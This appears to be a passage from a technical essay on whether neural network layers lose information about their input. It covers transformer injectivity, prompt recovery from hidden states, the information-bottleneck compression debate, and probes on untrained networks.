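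The theorem's proof shows that the same thing happens in a transformer when step sizes are between 0 and 1. The absolute value of a step's Jacobian determinant is the factor by which the step stretches or compresses volume. The determinant is a real-analytic function of the weights and is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. The step therefore cannot squeeze a positive volume of weights into a set with no volume. This remains true after any fixed number of steps, however the training examples are grouped. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to other optimisers, such as Adam, provided their updates do not collapse volume either.

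The theorem concerns the last token's state, but it also implies that full layers are lossless. The model computes its final state from each earlier full layer, so two prompts that gave the same layer would also give the same final state, which the theorem rules out. The losslessness of full layers is premise 1 of the triviality argument, for one class of models. A theorem about causal abstraction also relies on injectivity. The result holds both before and after training, so being lossless does not distinguish a trained language model from an untrained one.

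The theorem has several limits. Two tokens with identical input vectors would be interchangeable in every prompt, although random initialisation produces identical vectors with probability zero. The proof does not cover models with ReLU, or training runs that clip the weights or gradients or use low-precision updates. It also does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions, and extending it to vision transformers is an open problem.

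A more basic difficulty is that a computer stores each weight with a limited number of bits. The weights it can store therefore form a finite set, and every finite set has measure zero. A theorem that allows exceptions of measure zero cannot, strictly speaking, rule out collisions in any model that runs on a computer. It also sets no minimum distance between states. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual models have collisions.

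### Searching for collisions

The same paper reports a search for collisions among 100,000 prompts drawn from Wikipedia, two large collections of text and a collection of Python code. For each model, the researchers computed the last token's state for every prompt and compared all pairs, about 5 billion. They counted two states as a collision if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶, and found none in any layer of any model. The table gives the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in four of the models.

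| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest of these distances is a thousand times the threshold. The distances grow with depth, but Von Strauss found that in Llama and Qwen models the states also get longer, and that the separation stays roughly level relative to their average length. The growth therefore does not show that deeper layers separate prompts better.

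A random sample contains few near-identical prompts, which are the most likely to collide. The researchers therefore took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states. In Gemma 3 1B this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. These tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ prompts of 1,024 tokens. They show that collisions are rare or absent among the kind of prompts people write, and von Strauss gives the same caution about his own similar results.

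### Recovering the prompt

If a layer is lossless, it should in principle be possible to recover the prompt from it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* presents an algorithm, SipIt, that does this using the model's own weights. In a left-to-right model, the layer's state at the first token depends only on that token, so SipIt runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the observed state. It then keeps that token fixed and finds the second in the same way, continuing to the end of the prompt. It uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first.

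The researchers tested SipIt on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Ninety were meaningful sentences and ten were random strings of tokens. SipIt recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took 65 minutes, and an older method that searches with gradients recovered nothing.

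SipIt's search is manageable because it uses the states at all 20 positions, not just the last one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so SipIt needs at most 20 × 50,257 trials, or about a million. Checking whole prompts one at a time against only the last state might take 50,257²⁰ trials, or about 10⁹⁴. Using all the states also means that each one has to supply only the identity of one more token, which is at most 15.6 bits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that full layers of GPT-2 Small are lossless on ordinary short prompts, and the triviality argument is about full layers. The experiment does not test the stronger claim that the last state identifies the whole prompt.

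### Rounding and the counting check

Real networks do not have exact states, because computers round numbers and engineers often round them further to save memory, which is called quantisation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* reports that rounding the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits caused no collisions in its tests and increased the smallest distance between final states. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network that still computes its activations at higher precision, whereas rounding the activations can merge two states directly.

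Von Strauss gives a condition under which rounding activations is safe. Let m be the smallest distance between any two states in a set of prompts. If each state moves by less than m/2, no two can meet. Rounding to multiples of δ moves each of a state's d numbers by at most δ/2, so the whole state moves by at most √d × δ/2. There can be no collisions if

δ < m/√d.

A state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the condition requires δ to be less than m/64. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the number of available levels from 256 to 16 and makes the steps 17 times as large. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so breaking it makes collisions possible but not certain.

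Von Strauss started from 100,000 texts, mainly film reviews and web pages, and looked for different prompts that produced exactly the same state at the last token. He found none at the models' normal 16-bit precision and none after rounding the states to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts had identical states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. He used a crude rounding method, with one step size per layer based on that layer's largest activation, and notes that better methods could cause less distortion.

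A few collisions make little difference to mutual information. As the previous section showed, the information that a state loses about a property Z is I(Z;X|H), which can't exceed H(X|H), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the state is known. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely prompts and rounding merges 1,713 separate pairs of them. Knowing the state then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty for 3.4% of the prompts and none for the rest, so H(X|H) is 0.034 bits. The state therefore loses at most 0.034 bits about any property of the prompts, compared with the 16.6 bits needed to identify a prompt. Showing that a layer is not quite injective thus does little to help a defender of the information-only criterion.

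Counting proves that some long prompts must produce the same state at a single position. GPT-2 Small's state at one token consists of 768 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 12,288 bits, so there are at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ different states. The longest prompt the model accepts has 1,024 tokens, and specifying an arbitrary one takes 1,024 × log₂ 50,257, or about 15,990 bits. Full-length prompts therefore outnumber states by a factor of about 2³⁷⁰⁰, so some of them must share the same state at the last token. The same is true for any length above 786 tokens.

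This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes real numbers of unlimited precision. With 32-bit numbers, the state has 24,576 bits, so counting no longer rules out injectivity. Also, nearly all of the 50,257¹⁰²⁴ possible prompts are meaningless strings that nobody will type. If ordinary text takes about 5 bits per token to specify, a full-length prompt takes about 5,100 bits, which would fit easily. So the last state may still be different for each prompt that occurs in practice. Full layers do not have this problem, because each additional token adds 12,288 bits of state.

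### Inversion in practice

SipIt uses the states at every position, which avoids the harder problem of recovering the input from the last state alone. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, a paper from February 2026, attempts that problem. It distinguishes three senses of invertibility. Transformers are not invertible over arbitrary inputs, but the paper regards invertibility over a finite collection of texts as almost certain. The third sense is practical and requires that someone be able to find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing, which the paper sets at no more than about 24 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI models.

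To test the practical sense, the paper describes training a second network, the decoder, to reproduce each text from the last token's final state in a frozen, trained model. The models tested were BERT large, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and Qwen 3 0.6B. The decoders got 35% to 40% of the tokens right for texts of 16 tokens, but only 5% to 6% for texts of 512 tokens.

Autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress a text into one state and reproduce it, help to test whether the decoder was simply too weak. A new decoder, trained in the same way on 512-token texts with the autoencoder's encoder frozen, recovered 77% of the tokens when the encoder was a masked mixer but only 34% when it was a transformer. The method can therefore recover much of a long text from a single state, although it recovers less from transformers. From a small transformer trained to predict the next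 token, it recovered 5.0% of the tokens, hardly more than the 4.7% from an untrained one.

A decoder, like any probe, can miss information that is present, so the results do not support the paper's conclusion that language model states contain little information about their input, if "information" means Shannon information. The small transformer's state had 512 numbers, which could hold 8,192 bits at 16 bits each, while an arbitrary 512-token text in its 8,000-token vocabulary takes only about 6,600 bits. The experiment does show that a state can differ for every text in a collection, and so meet the information-only criterion for every property of those texts, while a decoder with substantial training recovers about one token in twenty.

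### Stages that lose information

Outside language models, premise 1 is often doubtful and sometimes false. ReLU is the most common reason for doubt, but whether a ReLU layer loses information depends on its width and weights. In the toy network of the first section, a single ReLU unit gave the same output for −2 and −1. With two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the states for −2, −1, 1 and 2 are (0,2), (0,1), (1,0) and (2,0), so the layer is lossless. In a residual network, the skip connection may also preserve what a ReLU inside a block removes.

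Width matters most when there is noise. Foggo and Yu (2020), in *On the Maximum Mutual Information Capacity of Neural Architectures*, calculated the most information about the input that a layer can have if one adds random noise to its activations. In their simplest case the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the noise also has variance 1, the activation function is linear, and the squares of the weights may sum to at most F. The maximum is then

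(n/2) log₂(1 + F/n) bits,

where n is the number of inputs or the number of units, whichever is smaller. With 100 inputs and F = 300, a layer of 100 units can have up to 100 bits and a layer of 10 units only 24.8. In a fully connected network with several layers, the narrowest one determines n. Without noise or rounding, width imposes no such limit.

Foggo and Yu also found that ReLU does not change this maximum. For given weights, ReLU can only lower the information, but a network can avoid the loss by adding large constants to its activations so that almost none are negative. Their result does not show whether trained ReLU networks reach the maximum.

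Pooling is harder to avoid. Max-pooling replaces a group of neighbouring activations with the largest, so (3, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 2, 1) both become 3. This loses the position of the largest value and the other three values, unless another part of the layer also encodes them. RevNet kept steps of this kind, and i-RevNet had to replace them to become invertible. Even i-RevNet finishes by averaging over positions, applying a ReLU and computing 1,000 class scores.

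The last step of a classifier, choosing one label, loses the most information. A choice among 1,000 labels carries at most 10 bits, and the choice of one token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries at most 15.6 bits, however long the prompt. At such stages the information-only criterion can distinguish between states. If a network labels a photograph "lion", the label shows how the network classified the animal but gives very little information about the time of day, even though an earlier layer may still carry that information in full.

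## What measured changes in mutual information reflect

Training cannot change how much information a lossless layer carries about its input. Yet researchers have published curves in which a layer's information about its input rises and then falls as the network learns. If those curves were accurate, trained layers would be discarding parts of the input, and premise 1 of the triviality argument would be false for them.

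### Fitting and compression

The dispute began with *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017), which studied a small network. The network had to assign each of the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, all equally likely, to one of two classes. Its layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, with tanh as the activation function. The researchers trained 50 copies from different starting weights, in most cases on about 85% of the inputs.

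Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer in the information plane, a graph with I(X;H) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;H) on the vertical axis, where Z is the class. Each layer is a point that moves as the network trains. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the class. For thousands of epochs after that, they lost information about the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby called these phases fitting and compression. They attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small samples of the data. They also believed that compression was largely why the network didn't overfit, meaning learn quirks of its training data that don't hold for new data.

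The exact values cannot follow this pattern. A layer that gives each of the 4,096 inputs its own state carries log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits about the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the layers of a tanh network do this for almost all weights. Every hidden layer, even one with only two units, therefore carries 12 bits at every epoch.

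Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's figures were lower because they sorted the activations into bins. They divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals and treated two states as the same if each unit's activation fell into the same interval in both. If B is the binned state, their estimate was I(X;B), which equals H(B). When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bins, the curves approached 12 bits.

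### How bins produce a rise and a fall

A single tanh unit can reproduce both phases. Suppose its input x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, its state is tanh(wx), and the positive weight w grows during training. Because tanh is strictly increasing, the four states always differ, so the true mutual information between input and state stays at 2 bits.

| Weight w | States | True information | Bins of width 0.5 | Bins of width 0.1 | Bins of width 0.001 |
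|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | −0.159, −0.080, 0.080, 0.159 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.762, −0.462, 0.462, 0.762 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | −0.99999, −0.995, 0.995, 0.99999 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With a small weight, the states lie close to zero, and the widest bins can only separate positive from negative. A medium weight spreads the states over four bins. A large weight saturates the unit, pushing the activations against the limits of −1 and 1, where they share bins again. With bins of width 0.5, the unit therefore appears to gain information and then compress as the weight grows. With bins of width 0.1, it appears only to compress, and with bins of width 0.001, the measured information doesn't change.

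Binning also limits the information estimate for a narrow layer. Two units with 30 bins each have 900 binned states, so the estimate for a two-unit layer can't exceed log₂ 900 = 9.8 bits. At least 2.2 of the 12 bits will seem to be missing, whatever the network does. If training pushed the activations for half of the 4,096 inputs into the bin at one corner of a layer's range and the other half into the bin at the opposite corner, the estimate would drop to 1 bit, even if all 4,096 exact states still differed.

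### Replacing tanh with ReLU

If saturation causes the fall, an activation function without an upper limit should remove it. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They reproduced the two phases using Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's code and then changed tanh to ReLU. They used 100 equal bins between the smallest and largest activations that occurred during training, because ReLU activations can grow without limit. The estimated information about the input rose in every ReLU layer and never visibly fell.

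The toy unit behaves the same way. With ReLU, its states are 0, 0, w and 2w, and its true information is 1.5 bits. Bins of width 0.5 give 0 bits for w = 0.08 and 1.5 bits for both w = 0.5 and w = 3. The positive states keep moving apart as w grows, so they never share a bin again.

Saxe and colleagues also tested the proposal that random sampling during training causes compression. They trained networks with batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. The tanh networks still compressed, so random sampling is not a necessary cause. Compression also did not coincide with good performance on new data. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the inputs compressed substantially while overfitting, and ReLU networks generalised well without compressing.

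The argument then turned to the estimators. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) reports that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during peer review that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still did not find both phases in ReLU networks. Another group then found both phases in the disputed ReLU example using a new estimator. Saxe and colleagues' own results are also not entirely clear for a larger tanh network trained on handwritten digits. Their text reports compression, but the graph's caption reports it only in the final layer.

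Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the experiments that followed. In Lorenzen and colleagues' summary of his review, six studies observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Schwartz-Ziv co-wrote one of the six that did not, a later paper on infinitely wide networks. Lan and Barner (2020), in *A Probabilistic Representation of Deep Learning for Improving The Information Theoretic Interpretability*, trace the disagreement to the different probability distributions that researchers assumed for a layer's states. That explanation fits the toy example, in which the choice of bins alone determines whether the measured mutual information rises, falls or stays the same.

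### Adding noise to the network

Goldfeld and colleagues changed the network so that the mutual information would be finite and could vary. They added a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation β, to the output of every hidden unit, both during and after training, so each layer received the noisy output of the layer before it.

With noise, information depends on the distance between states. Two equally likely states carry about 0.91 bits if they are four standard deviations of the noise apart, but only about 0.16 bits if they are one standard deviation apart. Unlike exact mutual information, noisy information therefore partly measures geometry. Doubling every activation without changing the noise increases the noisy information.

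Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a single noisy tanh unit that has four possible inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and is trained to separate 3 from the rest. The weight starts at zero, so all four states coincide and the information is 0 bits. As the weight grows, the states spread out, and once fully separated they carry 2 bits. The unit then saturates. The state for −1 merges with the state for −3, which leaves 1.5 bits, and later the state for 1 joins them, which leaves 0.81 bits. This equals the entropy of the class, so the only information left is whether the input was 3.

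The result depends on the amount of noise. If β is large, the states for −3, −1 and 1 are never distinguishable, so the information only rises, from 0 to 0.81 bits. If there is no noise, the information jumps to 2 bits as soon as the weight is nonzero and stays there. So the same unit with the same training can show compression, steady growth or no change after the initial jump.

The full experiments used Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's architecture and task.

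| Network | Noise β | Test accuracy | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.005 | 97% | Rises, then falls |
| Tanh, with weights kept close to orthonormal | 0.005 | 98% | No lasting fall |
| Linear | 0.01 | 89% | Falls |

In the plain tanh network, information in the three-unit fifth layer grew until epoch 28 while the states moved apart. Around epoch 80, states of the same class began to cluster and the information dropped. Later the units saturated, the clusters moved into opposite corners of the layer's range, and the information dropped further.

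To check that clustering was the cause, Goldfeld and colleagues trained a tanh network with a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that they could not stretch the states much. Most units did not saturate, the states did not form tight clusters, and the compression disappeared. Accuracy on new inputs was slightly higher than without the penalty, which is further evidence that networks do not need compression to generalise. Saturation isn't the only cause of clustering. The linear network has no saturating units, but its information still fell as it projected the states into fewer dimensions. Saxe and colleagues, however, found no compression in linear networks on a different task.

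Noise makes mutual information meaningful but not easy to estimate. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units in the layer. For one of these small networks, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples to keep the error at about 10% of the graph's vertical scale. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the estimates.

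### Whether the noise belongs to the network

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that some noise is necessary because exact mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. Kolchinsky and colleagues also recommend noisy or rounded states when inputs and activations are continuous. But a researcher can add noise to the network itself or only to the calculation of mutual information. Saxe and colleagues object that the binning in the original experiments was somewhat arbitrary because it was not part of the network's operation.

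When an analyst adds noise to a hidden state to calculate mutual information, the result can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose two linear networks each have one hidden unit, which multiplies the input by w₁, and an output unit, which multiplies the hidden state by w₂. One network has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, and the other has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, so both output their input unchanged. If the input and the added noise are both normally distributed with variance 1, the mutual information between the input and the noisy hidden state is ½ log₂(1 + w₁²), which is 0.5 bits for the first network and 3.3 bits for the second.

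If the noise instead occurs inside the networks, the output of the network with w₁ = 1 is typically off by 1. The other network shrinks the noise along with the state, so its output is typically off by only 0.1. The hidden states still carry 0.5 and 3.3 bits respectively, but these figures now measure how well the output unit can recover the input.

This distinction also matters for claims about what a state represents. In the saturated toy unit, bins of width 0.1 merge the states 0.995 and 0.99999, but the next layer of a deterministic network receives the exact numbers, and a unit that multiplies them by 1,000 would separate them by about 5. The network can therefore still use the difference even though the binned estimate has fallen. If the network itself rounded its activations to the nearest tenth, no later layer could recover the difference.

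Results from noisy networks apply to ordinary deterministic networks only if the noise is small. Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on handwritten digits. The deterministic network made about 50 errors on the validation images, as did one with noise level β = 0.05. The network with β = 0.2 made 86 errors, and the one with β = 0.5 made about 2,200. At low noise levels, the internal states also resembled those of the deterministic network. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), such networks are therefore a reasonable stand-in for deterministic ones. This similarity supports using them to study how internal states move during training, but it doesn't mean that the exact mutual information in a deterministic network falls.

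### Exact values in rounded networks

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to estimate mutual information by building the rounding into the network. Each activation had 8 bits, so a unit could take at most 256 values. The network passed only the rounded values to the next layer, both during and after training. They could then calculate the exact mutual information for the dataset by counting how often each state occurred. They trained Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's architecture 50 times with tanh and 50 times with ReLU, for 8,000 epochs each.

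The output layer went through fitting and compression with both activation functions. It has to lose some information, because its two numbers always sum to 1 and so have only about 256 possible combinations, which can carry only about 8 of the 12 bits. In the tanh networks, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the information in earlier layers stayed almost constant. In the ReLU networks, no hidden layer compressed. So compression occurs in some rounded tanh networks, as Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported, and it depends on the activation function, as Saxe and colleagues said.

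The experiments also show that post-hoc binning can mislead. When Lorenzen and colleagues sorted the activations of an ordinary ReLU network into 30 bins, the estimated information about the class rose from one layer to a later one, which the data processing inequality forbids. Networks that ran on 4-bit activations gave curves similar to the binned estimates but fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues infer that coarse binning ignores information that an ordinary network needs.

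They then trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits. When the hidden layers narrowed from 16 units to 8, 4 and 2, the exact information went through small compression phases, but accuracy reached only about 90%. Wider networks and a convolutional network exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers lost so little that the information stayed at its maximum throughout training, even with 8-bit activations. So although rounding makes premise 1 false in principle, it made almost no difference in the more accurate networks. Much the same was true of rounded activations in language models, as the previous section described.

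### What the corrected measurements support

The best-supported finding is that training often brings states of the same class closer together. Goldfeld and colleagues observed this in deterministic networks too, without relying on mutual information. In a convolutional network, they compared distances between images of the same digit with distances between images of different digits. The two sets of distances overlapped heavily in the first two layers but had separated in the last two after a single epoch.

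The binned estimate for the full layers did not show this. Even with two bins per unit, it stayed close to 13.3 bits, the maximum for 10,000 images, at every layer and epoch, because the layers had so many units that almost every image still had its own combination of bins. The estimates for single units in the third layer did decline gradually over training. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that binned estimates can help track clustering but do not accurately measure mutual information.

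Amjad and Geiger draw a related distinction between statistical compression, in which a layer keeps no more information than the task requires, and geometric compression, in which it maps each class to a dense cluster. A deterministic tanh network can compress geometrically while its states keep all 12 bits. In such a network, a drop in the binned mutual information curve is evidence that the layer has changed the format of its information. Under the information-only criterion, the layer still represents everything it did before.

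A defender of the criterion could count only information that survives a given amount of noise. In the one-unit example, the trained unit would then represent the class but not the difference between −3 and −1, whereas under exact information it represents both. If the noise is part of the network, the network determines the amount. In a deterministic network, someone has to choose the amount of noise, β, which raises the same difficulty as choosing the predictors for V-information.

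Noise from outside the network can also make the information finite. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, study pairs of datasets that describe the same system, such as two sets of noisy measurements, rather than the layers of a network during training. They compress each dataset to k numbers and look for the smallest k at which the estimated information between them stops growing. In one test, four hidden variables shared 2 bits in total, and fixed nonlinear functions turned them into 500 observed numbers. The method correctly found k = 4. Adding noise to the observations lowered the estimate in bits but left k unchanged. A simpler, popular estimator gave k = 5 for the same data, so the result still depended on the form of the estimator.

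We can learn little about any particular property of the input from even a sound measurement of I(X;H), because it adds up information about everything in the input. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 100 inputs, 30 relevant to the task and 70 irrelevant, and added noise when calculating the information. The layer's total information about the input showed no compression phase, but its information about the irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell, while its information about the relevant ones increased. The total alone would not have shown that the network was learning to ignore most of its input.

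## What can be decoded from untrained networks

Premise 3 of the triviality argument says that probes succeed even on untrained networks. The injectivity theorem implies that a left-to-right transformer with random weights carries all the information in its prompt. But a layer that assigned each prompt a unique random serial number would also carry all that information, and a probe could not use those numbers to predict anything about new prompts. The theorem therefore does not establish premise 3, which needs experimental evidence. Since 2018 researchers have probed untrained networks on sentences, images and molecules, and how well the probes perform depends on the property being decoded and the number of labelled examples used to train them.

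### Sentences

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) tests which training task teaches a network the most grammar. It uses long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sentence word by word and carry a state forward. Zhang and Bowman trained some LSTMs to predict the next word, some to translate English into German, some to generate a neighbouring sentence and some to reproduce their input. They left others untrained, with weights drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1.

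A probe with one hidden layer then predicted a label for each word from the LSTM's state at that word. The label was either a part of speech (45 possible tags) or a supertag (1,327 possible tags), which describes how a word can combine with its neighbours. Zhang and Bowman compared the probes with a rule that gives each word its most common tag in the labelled data. The table shows accuracy for the better of the two LSTM layers.

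| Labelled data used | Task | Most common tag | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Part of speech | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| 10% | Part of speech | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| 1% | Part of speech | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| 100% | Supertag | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| 10% | Supertag | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| 1% | Supertag | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the labelled data, from a collection of about 50,000 sentences, the untrained LSTM was 3 points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. It beat the LSTMs trained to reproduce their input, whose best scores were 93.1% on parts of speech and 84.5% on supertags. With 1% of the data, a few hundred sentences, the untrained LSTM did worse than the simple rule, while the best trained LSTM's scores fell by only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

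Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on untrained LSTMs were memorising. If a probe can identify the surrounding words from the state, it can learn which combinations of words go with which tags, given enough examples. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from about 1,000 candidates. The probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one, so training had made neighbouring words harder to identify even though it made grammar easier to extract.

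The experiment also showed that differences between layers can come from the architecture. Probes for parts of speech did better on the first LSTM layer than on the second in most of the trained networks, and the untrained LSTMs showed the same pattern. The second layer of the untrained LSTMs was also better than the first for identifying distant words. This casts doubt on the common practice of attributing such differences to training, for example by concluding that training puts simple grammar in the lower layers.

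Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, started from word vectors that other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. They used random weights only to combine the vectors of a sentence into a single state of 4,096 numbers. The first of their three methods multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, for example by taking the largest value in each position. The second was a random LSTM, and the third was an echo state network, a type of recurrent network designed to work with fixed random weights. Wieting and Kiela trained only a linear classifier on the resulting states.

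Across ten tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising paraphrases, the best random method scored on average 1.7 points lower than InferSent, an encoder trained on a large set of labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points higher than SkipThought, an encoder that took about a month to train. The comparison with SkipThought favours the random methods, because SkipThought used older word vectors. Wieting and Kiela conclude that much of the power of sentence encoders comes from the word vectors. Their result therefore shows that combining the word vectors needs little training for these tasks, but it is not evidence about networks in which the word vectors are random too.

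### Number and face units in vision networks

A probe can combine thousands of activations, but other studies look for single units that respond selectively to one kind of image, as neuroscientists do with neurons. *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) found units tuned to the number of items in an image, in a network trained only to recognise objects. *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2021) found number-selective units in an untrained network.

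The team had described the design in an earlier conference abstract, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. They took AlexNet, an image classifier, and randomly shuffled the trained weights of the filters in each convolutional layer. They showed the network patterns of 1 to 30 dots in three styles, so that a unit could not count as number-selective by responding to only one style. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights but keeps their values, so the network retained some trace of its training.

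*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) avoids that problem by drawing AlexNet's weights from a normal distribution. The network was shown faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, and some units still responded selectively to faces. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports a similar search for units selective for one of nine kinds of object, such as monitors or beds. The images were matched for brightness, contrast, position and size.

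Random weights can produce a unit tuned to a number. According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, a network can get number-selective units by summing units whose activity rises with the number of items and units whose activity falls. Let n be the number of dots, and suppose one unit computes r = ReLU(n − 5) and another computes f = ReLU(5 − n). A unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(3 − r − f) has an activation of 3 for five dots, 2 for four or six, and 0 for two or eight. Among many random combinations of weights, some will produce roughly this tuning without training.

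The tuning differs from what training produces. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* confirms that an untrained network has number-selective units, including some tuned to images with no items. But most of the number-selective units preferred the smallest or largest numbers, and their average responses varied more than after training. A larger share of real neurons prefer middle numbers.

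KAIST, the South Korean university where Kim and colleagues did their work, interprets the number result as a sign that innate abilities can arise from the statistics of randomly wired circuits, before any learning. This interpretation concerns where selectivity comes from, not whether a selective unit represents a number or a face. Under the information-only criterion, the unit does represent it if its activation carries enough information. But in the face experiments, the researchers had removed the layers that classify images, so no downstream system could have used the information.

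### Molecules and mislabelled photographs

More recent experiments directly compare trained and untrained versions of the same network. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied SynFlowNet, a generative flow network (GFlowNet) that builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and documented reactions. During training, it was rewarded for molecules with a high drug-likeness score. The researchers took the network's state, a vector of 256 numbers, for each of 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes on these vectors to predict eleven properties such as size, polarity and the presence of halogens, then did the same with an untrained network.

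The untrained network's probe scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's for every property. For drug-likeness, the probe explained 0.581 of the variance with the untrained network and 0.586 with the trained one, even though training had rewarded drug-likeness. For molecular size and weight, the untrained network scored slightly higher.

All the properties can be computed from the molecule's structure, which the network receives as input, and this helps explain the result. Training clearly changed the network, since only the trained one can generate high-scoring molecules. A S and colleagues conclude that their probes do not detect what training accomplished. They tested only one untrained network. They also divided the molecules between training and test sets at random, so they have not shown that the match would hold for molecules with unfamiliar skeletons.

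Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained image classifiers on data with some labels replaced at random. For each class, their probe finds the subspace accounting for 99% of the variance in the training images' states. It then assigns a new image to the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with that image's state. Before training, the classifiers' own outputs were no more accurate than guessing, but the probe's accuracy was well above chance.

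When many labels were corrupted, the probe on early layers of an untrained ResNet-18 classified new photographs more accurately than the network did at its best point during training. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this may be because those layers have 16,384 dimensions. The result reflects the difficulty of training on wrong labels as much as the quality of random states, since the classifier learned many of the wrong labels and the probe uses the labels differently.

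### Why random weights preserve so much

A random layer scrambles its input much less than a random serial number does, because it roughly preserves distances. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with m rows, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m. Let v be the difference between two inputs. Each entry of Wv then has mean 0 and variance ‖v‖²/m. There are m entries, so the expected squared distance between the two states is

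E‖Wv‖² = m × ‖v‖²/m = ‖v‖².

The standard deviation of the squared distance is √(2/m) times ‖v‖². With 768 rows this is 5%, so the distance itself is typically off by less than 3%. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to all pairs in a collection of inputs, and the number of rows needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Similar inputs therefore still have similar states after a random layer, and a probe can use this if similar inputs tend to have the same label.

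A ReLU after the matrix distorts distances, but pairs of inputs that start closer together than others tend to stay closer together. In a very wide random layer without constant terms, two inputs at right angles produce states about 71° apart, and a second such layer reduces the angle to about 60°. Over many layers, all the states drift towards the same direction and become harder to tell apart.

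Residual connections, which add each block's output to the existing state, slow this down. Suppose each of 24 random blocks adds a vector one tenth as long as the original state, in an unrelated direction. The final state is then √1.24 ≈ 1.11 times as long as the original, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1/1.11 ≈ 0.90, so the original state still makes up most of the final one. If each block instead added a vector as long as the original, the cosine would be only 0.20. What a probe can recover from a deep untrained transformer therefore depends partly on the scale of its random weights.

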